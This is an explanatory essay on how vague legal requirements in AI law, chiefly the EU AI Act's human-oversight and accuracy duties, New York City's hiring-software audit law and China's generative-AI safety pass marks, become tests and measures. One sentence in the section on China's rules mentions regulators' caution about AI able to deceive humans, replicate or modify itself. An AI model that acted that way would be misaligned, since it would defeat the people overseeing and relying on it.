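# Vague legal requirements for AI safety and how they become technical measures

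## From a legal phrase to an engineering task

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a 2024 law, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and places many duties on systems it calls high-risk, such as programs that score exams or sort job applications. One duty is to design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, while they are in use. The quotation comes from the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026.

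An engineer cannot build from that phrase alone, because it doesn't specify who the overseers are, how many systems each of them watches at once, what they see, or how long they have before the system's output takes effect. "Effectively" is also ambiguous. It could mean only that a person is able to step in, or it could mean that the people who step in must catch a fair share of the system's errors, in which case somebody has to decide what share. Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even there, the law allows exceptions for police and border work.

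The same problem occurs elsewhere in the Act. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Operationalisation means turning such a phrase into measures, tests and records that a team can implement and an authority can check.

### The steps, with a stop function as the example

Suppose a company sells software that controls the traffic signals at a city's junctions, and that its stated purpose includes preventing collisions. Article 14 requires, among other things, that the overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Turning that requirement into a finished product takes seven steps. The company's choices in the right-hand column are invented for illustration, because the Act does not specify any number of seconds or trials.

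| Step | What it produces | For the stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Legal phrase | The binding words | The system must be able to "come to a halt in a safe state" |
| Interpretation | A reasoned view of what the words demand of this system in this use | "Safe state" means that the junction runs a fixed timetable stored at the roadside; dark signals do not count |
| Requirement | A statement that is plainly true or false of the system | Within two seconds of a stop command the junction leaves AI control, shows red on all sides, then starts the fixed timetable |
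| Measure | Something that a team builds or organises | A button on the operator's console, wired so that it bypasses the AI software; a trained operator on every shift |
| Test | A procedure with a pass mark chosen beforehand | 1,000 stop commands, some with the network down or the software frozen, and no failures |
| Evidence | Records that an outsider can check | Test logs, software version, the reasons for choosing the fixed timetable |
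| Assessment | A judgement on whether the evidence shows that the system meets the legal phrase | The company examines its own file; an authority may examine it later |

Most of the difficulty is in the interpretation. For a program that sorts job applications, a safe halt may mean little more than switching it off and letting a recruiter read the applications. Traffic signals that go dark at rush hour are dangerous, so the company has to work out what the safe state is before anyone can design the stop button. The Act helps a little by requiring oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The company therefore knows which factors to consider, but it still has to argue how they apply to a particular junction.

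The second choice in the pass mark is how often the button may fail. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, a thousand without a failure show with 95% confidence that the button fails less than about 0.3% of the time, not that it never fails. (At a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is 0.997^1000, or about 5%.) Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on what a failed stop would do to the people at the junction, and on how much of that danger the law tolerates. Somebody has to choose the acceptance threshold, the value at which a system counts as good enough, and defend that choice.

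A company could pass this test and still fall short of Article 14. The requirement in the table covers only what happens after an operator presses the button, not whether the operator would notice that anything was wrong. Under Article 14, overseers should also understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

In practice, testing a technical measure can also change how the company interprets the legal requirement. If trials show that the fixed timetable delays ambulances, the company has to reconsider what "safe" meant.

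### Who has to do what

The Act divides the work mainly between providers and deployers. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, outside private life. In the example, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. If the city had instead hired a contractor to write the software and had run it under the city's own name, the city might be the provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) says this case needs careful analysis, because the definition does not settle how much control over outsourced development makes a party the provider. The Act's wording can therefore leave it unclear who is responsible for the work.

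The answer matters because most of the duties fall on the provider. For human oversight, the provider either builds in a measure such as the button, when that is technically feasible, or identifies one for the deployer to put in place, such as the trained operator on every shift. Deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it performs.

The system is judged against its intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions that the provider describes in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. So if the company advertises its software for motorway tunnels as well as city junctions, its definition of a safe state has to hold in tunnels too. The company cannot escape its obligations simply by describing the purpose narrowly, because oversight must also deal with misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee.

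*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), a legal and technical analysis of the Act's accuracy requirement, describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. The second is to be a product regulated under existing EU law, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside check before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring and safety components in transport infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses, and AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example involving a regulated product.

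High-risk systems must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and nearly all the substance is in Articles 9 to 15. Article 9 requires a risk management system, and Article 10 governs the data for training and testing. Article 11 covers technical documentation, Article 12 automatic logs, Article 13 the information that deployers need, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Several of these articles apply to the stop function. The company would probably identify the danger of dark signals under Article 9, explain the button to the city under Article 13 and keep the test logs under Article 11.

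Before sale comes the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the requirements. Its form depends on the kind of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* lays down:

- For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider carries out the check itself, with no outside body.
- For biometric systems, a provider that has applied the relevant harmonised standards (European technical standards made for this purpose) may choose between checking itself and going to a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. Without such standards it must go to the notified body.
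- For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure that already exists for that product, and the AI requirements become part of it.

Traffic control falls under the first of these rules. Under the set procedure for this self-check, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies its design and development process. The people who chose two seconds therefore also decide whether that was enough, which gives a company some reason to interpret the law in the way that costs it least.

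National market surveillance authorities provide a check on providers' self-assessments by monitoring systems once they are on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, a copy of the Act's penalty provisions, lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a provider that breaches its obligations. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses if self-checks protect people poorly. How well these measures restrain a lenient reading of the requirements depends on whether an authority inspects the provider's file, and on whether the file records the provider's interpretation as well as the test results.

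### Why the law leaves the technical means open

The law leaves out seconds and pass marks deliberately. EU legislation used to specify technical details product by product, which the European Commission's *'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) calls the "Old Approach". This was slow, and the details became outdated. Under the current New Legislative Framework, the law contains only essential requirements, which are binding statements of the result to achieve or the risk to address, without the technical solution. For example, a law on lifts can require that the cabin not fall and let engineers choose the brake, since better brakes may be developed later.

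Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that an essential requirement should be precise enough for somebody to write technical specifications from it. Even without these specifications, providers and authorities should be able to tell whether a product complies. The researchers think this has worked in many traditional sectors but is much harder for AI, because AI models are statistical and because judging their performance involves choices about whose errors matter most.

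The difficulty of turning legal wording into a test seems to vary a lot, even within a single article. Engineers have fitted machines with emergency stops for decades, and the "halt in a safe state" required of the stop function is close to what they are used to. A competent team could turn those words into a test, and another team could check the result. "Effectively overseen" is harder to test because it describes what a person and a machine achieve together. Two competent teams could read it in good faith and build quite different things.

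Five parties may end up interpreting such a phrase:

- The provider does so first, because it cannot design anything without deciding what the words mean.
- The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards at the Commission's request; using them is voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets the benefit of a legal presumption that it meets the requirement covered.
- The Commission publishes guidelines, and it can adopt "common specifications", a set of technical specifications of its own.
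- A national authority has to take a view when it inspects a system already on the market.
- Courts decide disputes, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word on what EU law means.

Less authoritative interpretations of a vague legal requirement generally come before more authoritative ones. A provider has to commit to its own interpretation years before a court is likely to rule, and that interpretation binds nobody else. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that would help a provider decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

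### The dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The lack of standards has already delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its rules apply from 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start on that date for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its recitals, the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law, attribute the postponement to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities.

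Sources disagree on when the EU adopted this amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which publishes the authentic text of EU laws, dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The Regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and took effect three days later.

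As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 14 yet, and some will not have to until long after the new dates. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start to apply may generally keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. For example, a program for sorting job applications that reaches private employers in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a stop function.

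Critics doubt that the extra time solves much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay doesn't change those demands. The delay helps with vague phrases to the extent that standards arrive in time and specify what the phrases leave open. By October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development.

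Raposo's verdict is a little harsh, because the amendment also reworked some of the Act's phrases. It replaced the duty to ensure that staff have enough AI literacy with a duty to take measures that support its development, so the Act now requires effort rather than a result. It also changed the definition of "safety component", which determines whether many systems count as high-risk. According to the European Union's recitals, the old definition was not clear enough for providers to tell whether it covered their systems. Under the new approach, a system fulfils a safety function if the provider means it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. This excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency.

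The traffic software therefore fulfils a safety function if the company sells it as a way to prevent collisions, but not if it sells the same code purely as a way to shorten queues. Selling it only to shorten queues may not be enough to take it out of the high-risk category, but the line is clearer than before, and the company has a large say in where it falls.

The amendment also added a new open phrase, "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, in its ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, and also any other system where such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has such safeguards. The recitals list candidates such as data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. They treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the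 art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, without defining how much reduction is sufficient. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, so providers of image generators have to decide that now, a year before Article 14 applies.

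## What makes a legal requirement vague, and why legislators accept it

Lawyers and engineers call phrases such as "effectively overseen" vague, but by "vague" they may mean any of at least five things. More technical detail helps with only some of them.

| What people call vague | Example from AI law | What technical detail can do |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases: the words clearly cover some cases, clearly leave out others, and leave some in doubt | A New York City law covers software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision. A recruiter who glances at the software's ranking after reading every application is a doubtful case | Draw a line, which will be partly arbitrary |
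| Ambiguity: the words have two separate meanings | The word *ānquán* in China's rules for generative AI can mean "safety" or "security" | Very little, though a definition cures it |
| Generality: one provision covers many different things | The AI Act's duty to keep automatic logs applies both to exam scoring and to surgical robots | Adapt the duty to each product; the wording has no fault to cure |
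| Under-specification: the law leaves details for somebody to fill in later | New York City requires audits of hiring software but doesn't lay down all the evidence an auditor must collect | Cure it |
| Dispute over values: people agree on the facts but not on what is right | A law forbids discrimination, and people disagree on whether that means equal treatment or equal results | Express a choice precisely once somebody has made it |

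The Chinese word comes from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The drafters' English title uses "security", but the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. A team that read "security" might spend its budget on keeping attackers out, while one that read "safety" might spend it on what the model writes for ordinary users. The drafters could settle which reading is right with a one-line clarification, but the teams could not settle it by measurement.

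Missing detail is easier to deal with. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that New York City's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors could agree on a common procedure for these steps without reopening any political question.

Disputes over values are the hardest, because a precise test can look like an answer to them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and more of the men have the required licence. Software that selects on the licence alone will pick more men. Somebody who thinks discrimination means treating people differently because of their sex will approve of the software, but somebody who thinks it means unequal results may not. A team could write a precise test for either definition, but choosing the test would mean taking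 a side in the dispute.

A single phrase often has several of these problems. Article 15's "appropriate level of accuracy" covers many kinds of system, names no metric, has borderline cases, and leaves open whose errors matter most. An engineer who chooses a metric solves only the second of these problems.

### Why no wording settles every case

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example of a doubtful case, a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general words their "open texture". However carefully lawmakers word a rule, cases will arise that it does not clearly include or exclude.

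Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot settle every case in advance. They cannot know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't imagined. In his example, lawmakers ban vehicles from a park to keep it peaceful and quiet, with cars in mind. They haven't weighed that quiet against a child's fun with an electric toy car, so somebody has to do so when the case arises.

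A longer rule helps with the cases people already know about. The park authority can add that bicycles are allowed and that ambulances may enter, but it can't list machines that nobody has built. This problem has probably already arisen with New York City's hiring law. The city passed it in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and it covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, classification or ranking. A language model can write a page of prose about each applicant. That page isn't obviously "simplified", though it may influence the recruiter more than a score would.

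Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher who debated Hart, thought that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined a group that wants to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that a ban on vehicles in the park was meant to keep it out. A compliance team that reads a requirement literally can therefore get it wrong even when the wording seems clear. This matters under the AI Act because the Court of Justice of the European Union regularly interprets provisions in light of their purpose.

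### The cost of deciding now or later

Hart's argument explains why some openness is unavoidable, but legislators often choose far more of it than they have to. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated that choice as a matter of cost. The article compares laws by when they get their content. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, has content that the lawmaker fixes in advance. An open norm, such as a duty to drive safely, gets its exact content only when somebody applies it to a case. (Legal theorists call an open norm a "standard", which invites confusion with the technical standards that engineers use.)

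A bright-line rule usually takes more effort to write than an open norm, because the lawmaker has to find out in advance what it should require. But an open norm is usually harder to use, because every company, and every authority or court that applies it, has to work out what it means. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

Take an invented example. A legislature wants software that sorts job applications to be accurate enough. Research and consultation for a fixed accuracy level would cost €2 million, and each company would then spend €5,000 on checking its system against the number. Writing "appropriate accuracy" would cost only €200,000, but each company would spend €45,000 on lawyers and engineers to decide what is appropriate. For *n* systems, the totals are:

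- bright-line rule: €2,000,000 + €5,000 × *n*
- open norm: €200,000 + €45,000 × *n*

The open norm and the bright-line rule cost the same at 45 systems. The open norm is much cheaper with 10 systems (€650,000 against €2.05 million), while the bright-line rule is cheaper with 400 (€4 million against €18.2 million).

The result changes if the fixed number is too strict for some jobs and too lax for others. Suppose this misfit costs an extra €30,000 per system on average. The rule then saves only €10,000 per system and takes 180 systems to pay for itself. If the misfit costs €40,000 or more, the rule never pays for itself. Rapid change in the technology has a similar effect, because the legislature has to pay for the research again before enough companies have used the old number.

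In the example, the public pays most of the cost of writing the rule, while companies pay most of the cost of interpreting the open norm. A legislature that considers only its own budget will therefore choose open norms too often. Costs would fall if the next 399 companies could use the first company's answer, as they could a published court ruling. But under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will keep their reasoning in their own files, so many will pay to answer the same question.

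Compliance matters as well as money. Kaplow also argues that if people can find out cheaply what a rule demands, they are more likely to follow it than to follow requirements that a court defines after they have acted.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), an encyclopaedia entry, distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, two characteristics that are easy to confuse. A single speed limit of 50 km/h and a table of limits for different roads, vehicles and weather are both fixed in advance, but the table is more detailed. A legislature that finds one number too crude can therefore write several instead of using a vague word such as "appropriate".

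### The argument for deliberate vagueness

The usual case for leaving words open in AI law can be set out in four premises:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes, so numbers in a statute soon become wrong.
2. The harm an AI system does depends on where and how people use it, so no single number suits every use.
3. Standards bodies, authorities and courts will know more later than the legislature knows now.
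4. Those bodies will settle the content in time, and companies will be able to rely on what they decide.

The argument fails without its last premise, that someone will fill in the content later, but people often leave that premise out. If nobody fills in the content, the legislature has left the decision to the companies instead of postponing it.

The speed of AI development is a good reason to keep most numbers out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no numbers at all, since a ministry or standards body can revise a technical document without going back to parliament. Some numbers also don't depend much on the state of the technology. The AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match addresses human error, and a better face-recognition model doesn't make it obsolete.

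The premise about context is stronger. No single number could define a safe stop for both traffic signals and software that sorts job applications. But this mostly shows that the law needs different content for different uses, which a legislature can also provide in advance. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how many similar systems there are. An open norm makes sense for an unusual use with three products on the market, but the case for one is much weaker for a use as common as sorting job applications.

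Bodies that interpret a vague requirement later know more than the legislature did, provided that cases reach them. Courts learn from disputes, and authorities from inspections and complaints. If few people complain and companies assess themselves, an authority may know little more after five years than the legislature did at the start. The details of the requirement may also come late, as with the EU's technical standards.

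Politics is probably also a large part of why legislators accept vague requirements. Legislators who disagree about values can all vote for a word like "appropriate", each hoping that whoever interprets it later will take their side. That doesn't justify the wording, but the compromise has some merit if the alternative is no law, because even a loosely worded duty makes companies keep records and gives an authority something to enforce.

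There are three main objections to deliberate vagueness. The first is that a company cannot obey a law if it can't find out what the law requires. The second is uneven enforcement. One national authority might accept a fixed timetable as a "safe state" for traffic signals while another rejects it, and an authority can also use a broad phrase to target companies it dislikes. The third is that regulated firms gain discretion over what the law means, and they benefit from interpretations that cost less to comply with. New York City's experience is mainly relevant to this third objection.

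### Fair notice in US law

The US Constitution requires laws to give fair notice. Courts can strike down a law as too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors on public works to pay at least the current daily wage in the locality or face criminal penalties. A contractor could not tell which of several wages counted, or what area the locality covered.

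An AI company would probably find this argument hard to use against a phrase like "substantially assist". In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said that business regulation may be vaguer than other law, because companies can be expected to read it before they act and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when penalties are civil rather than criminal. A company that clearly falls under a law can't defend itself by arguing that the law is unclear for someone else.

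*Johnson v. United States* (2015) slightly helped people who challenge laws as vague. The Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law even though some crimes clearly fell under it. But that provision added years to prison sentences, a much harsher penalty than a daily fine for a missing audit.

A company has a better chance of winning a vagueness challenge if an authority changes its interpretation without warning. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside the broadcasting regulator's orders against two television networks because it had tightened its indecency policy after the broadcasts in question. The vagueness doctrine may therefore be less effective at stopping legislators from writing vague phrases than at making authorities announce a strict reading before they punish anyone under it.

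### China's numerical rules

China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical requirements for generative AI. TC260's February 2024 document supports government measures under which companies file their services with the authorities. It instructs companies to assess the safety of their services when they file, either themselves or through an outside agency, and to submit the report. The assessment covers 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, several kinds of discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and privacy violations.

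| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, screened with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of them |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
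| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5% |

A company that reads this knows what work to plan and can check whether it has passed, and an outside agency can repeat the test. A model that refused everything would pass one of the two refusal tests but fail the other, so a company can't pass both by making its product useless.

Fourteen months later, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a full national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures in the table stayed the same, but most of them moved into an appendix marked "for reference". The main text kept the 90% pass rate for the model's answers and a rule against using any data source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content.

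The pass rates still leave a lot out. Chance can decide whether a model near the threshold passes. If the threshold is 90%, a model that gives acceptable answers 90% of the time has about an even chance of passing, since its score on a random sample of 1,000 questions from a large bank will usually fall between about 88% and 92%. This is a small problem, and a bigger sample would reduce it.

Pooling all 31 risks into one rate is a more serious problem. The question bank should have at least 2,000 questions, with as few as 20 on some of the risks. One of these is endangering somebody's physical or mental health. If a bank of 2,000 has 20 questions on that risk and the model answers all 20 dangerously, its score falls by about one percentage point. It could do equally badly on several other risks and still pass. The rate also gives the same weight to a leaked trade secret as to advice that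 could kill someone.

The score also depends on the question bank, which each company builds itself. The documents specify how many questions each risk needs but not how hard they must be. A company with easy questions can therefore score better than one with a safer model and harder questions.

The numerical requirements also depend on vague phrases. To compute a pass rate, somebody has to decide whether each answer contains "false and harmful information" or harms the national image, and two honest assessors could label the same answers differently. The companies have to draw up their own procedures for making these judgements, so which answers count towards the 90% is partly a matter of opinion.

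Some dangers have no numerical pass mark. In 2024 TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard no longer contains the passage. A company that aims only to meet the pass marks has no reason to check for these abilities.

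The Chinese drafters also made one precise rule vaguer. The 2024 document told companies to take measures such as suspending service to users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard changes this to "many times" in a row or "a certain number of times" in a day, and leaves companies to set and announce the number. The drafters give no reason. Perhaps the fixed limits didn't suit some services, since a chatbot for schoolchildren and one for adult fiction writers have very different users.

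Regulated firms also helped set the fixed numbers in the 2025 standard, whose drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. A company can influence a bright-line rule while the number is still a draft, whereas it influences an open norm by interpreting the phrase. Influence at the drafting stage is arguably better for the public, because everyone can read the final number and criticise it.

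### "Substantially assist" in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

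The city tried to make the phrase precise. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, issued rules that apply it in three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

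The law applies if, for example, an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and the CV 30%. If the weights are 30%, 35% and 35%, and the score never overrules a decision, the law doesn't apply, even though the software may be the same. The main difficulty now is that whether the law applies depends on how the employer makes decisions internally, which the employer can change and outsiders cannot see. Borderline cases are a smaller problem because the definition is fairly sharp.

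In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked in its first months. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job pages as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

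Only 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit report, and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

These counts do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

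- The employer doesn't use such software.
- It uses the software but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its software falls outside the law.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is keeping it back to avoid legal trouble.
- It sends its notices to candidates by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, where an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. This is consistent with employers reading the definition in their own favour, but some may have had no such software.

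The law's wording directly explains only one of the seven reasons, the employer's decision that its software falls outside the law. The wording has a larger indirect effect, because outsiders can't tell an employer that is hiding a bad audit from one that uses no such software when both can say that the law doesn't apply.

The published audits suggest that some employers may be withholding audits with bad results. An audit reports an impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows even software with a very low ratio once the employer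 publishes the audit. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that much of the software on the market scores lower than that. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had still found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all such software, so again nobody can say how many reports are missing.

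In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The problems it found would have occurred under almost any wording of the law. Auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and according to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

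The Comptroller's second check comes closest to separating weak enforcement from unclear scope. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. All of these companies had already published audits, so for the most part they had accepted that the law applied to them. The definition of covered software therefore can't explain the gap. The law's other vague terms, such as "independent" auditor and "clear and conspicuous" publication, may explain a little of it. But the city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which seems a more likely cause.

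Sources disagree on whether the agency could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, summarising the Comptroller, say that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it. The Comptroller's account is probably more reliable, because the Comptroller's staff interviewed the agency and read its procedures.

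So the wording and the enforcement both failed, and each made the other worse. An agency that waits for complaints depends on job seekers, who can't tell whether they have grounds to complain because they can't know how an employer weighs a score. These studies can't show how many of the missing audits are due to each cause.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. More recently, the agency has become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, describes a more aggressive commissioner with more money and staff.

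A larger staff would help with misrouted calls and careless reviews. But inspectors would still have to reconstruct how an employer weighed the score to show that it had wrongly treated itself as exempt. Wright and colleagues would remove that step by extending the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. An inspector could then settle most cases by looking at the software. The drawback is that the law would also apply to employers who buy a scoring tool and barely look at the scores.

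## Words that mean different things to lawyers, engineers and sector experts

Suppose a hospital asks a software company whether it has validated its program for spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the company truthfully answers yes, with 92.5% accuracy. The hospital ends up believing something false, even though both sides use "validated" correctly by the standards of their own professions.

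A doctor would take "validated" to mean that somebody has shown the program works on the kind of patients who will depend on it. In machine learning, validation usually happens earlier, when developers try several versions of a model on data they have set aside and keep the one that does best. Suppose the company trained 20 versions, each right 90% of the time, and tried them on the same 500 X-rays. Chance alone would spread their scores, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500)). If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. The best-scoring version would therefore score about 92.5%, but it would still be right about 90% of the time on similar patients.

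The AI Act's definitions match the engineers' usage. In the European Commission's published text, "validation data" are for evaluating and tuning a system, while "testing data" are for an independent evaluation that confirms its performance before sale, so the hospital should have asked about testing. But the Act also requires providers to have "examination, test and validation procedures", where "validation" probably has a broader meaning. A lawyer who relied on the definition of validation data could misread that duty.

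### Five words in four vocabularies

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a joint AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. The table paraphrases its definitions and compares them with the AI Act, common usage in machine learning, and usage in medicine. In medicine, regulators and standards bodies have defined most of these words for devices or clinical trials.

| Word | AI Act | Machine learning | ISO/IEC 22989 | Medicine |
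|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | A model's average error over the data it will meet | The effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Bias | No definition; Article 10 targets biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | A constant in a formula, a systematic error, or unequal results between groups | A systematic difference in the treatment of some objects, people or groups compared with others | A systematic error that pushes a study's result away from the truth |
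| Transparency | No formal definition; Article 13 requires enough of it for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly | Usually, how far people can follow a model's inner workings | Appropriate information about the system is available to those it concerns | Clear communication of a device's use, development, performance and, where available, logic |
| Validation | A definition of "validation data" only: data for evaluating and tuning a trained system | Comparing and tuning models on data kept out of training | Confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific use | Showing that the output is clinically meaningful for the intended patients and use |
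| Safety | No definition; the Act lists it beside health and fundamental rights | Often, keeping a model from giving harmful answers or pursuing goals that nobody intended | The expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Freedom from unacceptable risk |

The matching definitions of risk can also mislead. Medical device makers and the AI Act both define risk by the probability and severity of harm. Device makers look for injuries and for damage to health, property or the environment, while the AI Act also counts harm to fundamental rights. If a hospital's scheduling software makes patients from one ethnic group wait longer for routine appointments, without medical consequences, a device maker's risk file may contain nothing about it.

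The ISO definition differs more from the Act's because it covers uncertainties about a company's own objectives. A company can fill a risk register with late deliveries and lost customers, none of which is a risk under the Act. An engineer who claims to have "minimised risk" may mean only that the model makes few errors on average, counting a missed pneumonia the same as a false alarm.

The AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently. Under the Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function *or* if its failure endangers people or property. The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires a safety function *and* danger on failure, and excludes parts the machine cannot work without. Software that steers a robot arm can therefore meet the Act's definition but not the Regulation's. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026)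 studied employees of a large industrial company as they worked out which of the Act's risk categories their systems belonged to. "Safety component" was among the hardest terms for them, partly because of the two definitions. The paper warns that someone who knows the machinery definition may misclassify a system without noticing.

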